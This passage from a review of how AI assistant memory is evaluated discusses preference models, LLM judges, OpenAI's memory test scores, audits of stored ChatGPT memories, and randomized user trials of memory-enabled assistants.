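The two largest weights concern presentation. If adding memories makes a reply longer or gives it more headings, users may prefer it for that reason, and a team comparing replies with and without memories would wrongly attribute the preference to the stored facts. The team should therefore record the length and layout of both versions. The weights don't show that adding headings would itself make users prefer a reply, since longer and better-organized replies may differ in other ways too.

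The memory features still helped. On users the model had not trained on, it matched 62.5% of choices with the three memory features alone, 67.0% with the nine others, and 72.8% with all 12. On the quarter of pairs where it was most confident, it matched 88.8%, so a team could use the model for those pairs and ask people about the rest.

The trained model does better than other graders, but comparing it with the 55.0% baseline overstates the improvement. A much simpler rule would use only the name of the model that wrote the replies, choosing the version without memories for Gemini and the version with them for GPT-5.2 and Claude. The study's figures imply that this rule would match about 64% of the choices. The trained model's advantage over this rule is about 9 points, compared with 18 over the baseline.

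The same weights also apply to every user, although some people surely dislike headings. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) describes a judge that is given a summary of how the replies a particular user scored highly differed from those they scored lower, along with any reasons the user gave for being dissatisfied. Such a judge needs past ratings, which new users don't have.

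### Why judges do better at checking facts

LLM judges have done well in other memory studies, including PrefEval, where a manual check found few errors. PrefEval gave its judge the user's preference and asked whether the reply followed it. This is easy to decide when, for example, the preference is "dislikes jazz" and the reply recommends a jazz club.

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) checked a judge on a similar question, whether a reply showed any memory of something the user had just referred to. The judge marked 51.8% of 56 replies as showing memory, and two people marked 51.8% and 55.4%. Similar totals don't prove that they agreed on the same replies, and the two people agreed only moderately (0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed more on narrower questions about particular facts (0.70).

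Predicting which reply a user would prefer is harder than checking whether a reply used the context, because the user's preference isn't in the judge's prompt. The judge can check whether a reply mentions that the user works best around noon, but not whether the user found that helpful, obvious or slightly creepy. When two replies also differ in length, tone and content, the judge has to estimate how much this user cares about each difference.

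An LLM judge is a reasonable way to check a recipe for peanuts, but a team that wants to know whether people like the personalized recipe better has to ask them. Deciding whether a fact belongs in a reply falls somewhere between these tasks. PersistBench's judge, for instance, was stricter than a human annotator about unrelated facts.

### OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory on recall, following preferences and staying current. In a recall item, a photographer might ask what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and to pass, the reply must correctly use the camera equipment the user discussed in earlier chats. In a preference item, a vegetarian might ask for meal suggestions, and the reply should fit the diet. The test for staying current uses questions whose right answer changes over time, such as a request for takeout after the user returns from a trip.

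The scores below compare the original saved memories in 2024, saved memories with the first version of dreaming in 2025, and the rebuilt system in 2026. They come from ifeng's *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄*, a Chinese article about the release. The Decoder reports the same values for seven of the nine scores.

| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
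| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The largest gain was in staying current, and most of it came in 2025, when ChatGPT began building memories from past chats in the background. The 2026 system still failed a quarter of the items that tested staying current and 29% of the preference items.

The scores don't show how much memory contributed to the answers. OpenAI gives no score for ChatGPT without memory, and some meal plans suit a vegetarian by chance. OpenAI also doesn't say in its post whether it used the same language model in all three years. If each memory system ran with the model of its time, better models could account for part of the improvement.

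The tests also do little to measure over-use of stored facts. In nearly all of OpenAI's examples, the stored fact should affect the reply, so an assistant that used every fact in every answer might score well. OpenAI publishes no separate score for correctly leaving facts out, and it doesn't report whether users preferred the replies that passed.

### Audits of what ChatGPT stores

Outside researchers can't see most of what ChatGPT inserts in its prompts, but under European data protection law people can request a copy of their data and then donate it to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,050 saved memories from 80 people who did this. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates.

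Most entries in the audits appear to have been triggered by something other than explicit instructions, the example OpenAI gives. Dash and colleagues identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed some, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

They also found that 84% of the memories had a direct basis in what the user had said. This is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT rarely made up what it saved. It doesn't show that the memories were worth saving or that they improved later replies.

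About 7% of the memories contained information in specially protected categories, most often health, and 35% of participants had health information saved. GPT-4o classified the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time, so these percentages are approximate. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy is for ChatGPT not to save sensitive details such as health information unless the user asks. Strictly applied, that policy would stop ChatGPT from saving a peanut allergy mentioned in passing, which would protect the user's privacy but make it more likely to suggest a recipe with peanuts.

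*FORGETMENOT* (2026) audits commercial agents to find out what they store, disclose and delete. The researchers inspect the visible memory page where there is one, ask "What do you remember about me?" and then ask about individual attributes. They also set tasks that the agent can complete only by retrieving a particular attribute. The same tasks could show whether an agent uses a fact when nobody asks for it.

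None of these audits had users rate the replies. RPEval includes real failures from a commercial assistant, but a collection of failures can't show how common they are.

### Randomized trials with real users

A company could find out whether memory helps by switching it off for a random group of users and comparing their ratings with everyone else's. OpenAI's post reports no such comparison. Researchers have run similar trials with assistants they built themselves.

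*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had 992 people talk to an assistant about relationships once a day for five days. The assistant received a summary of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile drawn from a long questionnaire for another, and neither for a third.

People rated both personalized assistants as considerably more tailored to them. But they didn't rate the replies as significantly more competent or appropriate, and their ratings of the assistant's usefulness rose at about the same pace in all three groups. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. The study also assigned a new topic each day, which probably gave the assistant less chance to continue earlier conversations.

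After the first conversation, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the advice than those in the third group. The assistant with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, but it had instructions on how to personalize its replies. At least in that group, the instructions themselves may have made people less inclined to follow the advice.

In a longer trial by Sumida and colleagues, 40 people wrote to Luke, an AI diary companion built on GPT-4.1-mini, for four months and rated each session from 1 to 7. The software randomly chose one of seven memory settings for each session, so the same person experienced several. The most limited setting gave the model only a summary of earlier conversations. The others added past messages, up to the whole history.

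On standard recall questions, the model scored 19.7% with the summary alone and 70.1% with the whole history. In the 1,270 sessions with usable ratings, average satisfaction in every setting was within 0.06 standard deviations of the average for the summary alone, although the whole history took 22 times as many input tokens. Every setting included the summary, so the trial tested the value of adding more memory but had no comparison without memory.

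The average may have stayed flat because earlier conversations rarely came up, with clear references to them in only about 3.5% of sessions. In 48 sessions where the user brought up something from the past, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the reply showed that Luke remembered it. If good recall raised ratings by that much in 3.5% of sessions and made no difference in the rest, the average would rise by just 0.02 standard deviations, too little for this trial to detect. The 48 sessions came from only 16 people, and whether Luke remembered was not randomized, so the link could have other causes.

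Luke often failed in these moments even with the whole history in the prompt. One user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended, and Luke replied that this sounded like "a perfect way to unwind" without naming any of it. The same model could list the artists when the researchers asked directly. Its replies showed memory of the topic in 22.2% of such cases. GPT-5.5 reached 53.4% with only the summary, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4.1-mini.

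Bringing up the past unprompted had no clear benefit. Users took up the old topic in 19 of 64 cases. Once, Luke asked how a user's "little superhero" was doing, and the user wrote instead about a serious fight with their wife. In the eight sessions where the reminder came at a bad moment, ratings averaged about half a standard deviation below each user's norm.

Interviews can uncover problems that a single rating misses. *PAIR* (2026) had people use a conversational companion over several days, and twelve reported that it forgot things. One had to "list it all over again" after a conversation earlier the same day. Another found that the companion described their occasional activities as regular habits. Nine described corrections that didn't last, or eventually stopped making them. A company that counted corrections as a sign of errors would see the number fall when those users gave up, and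 might conclude that the companion's memory had improved.
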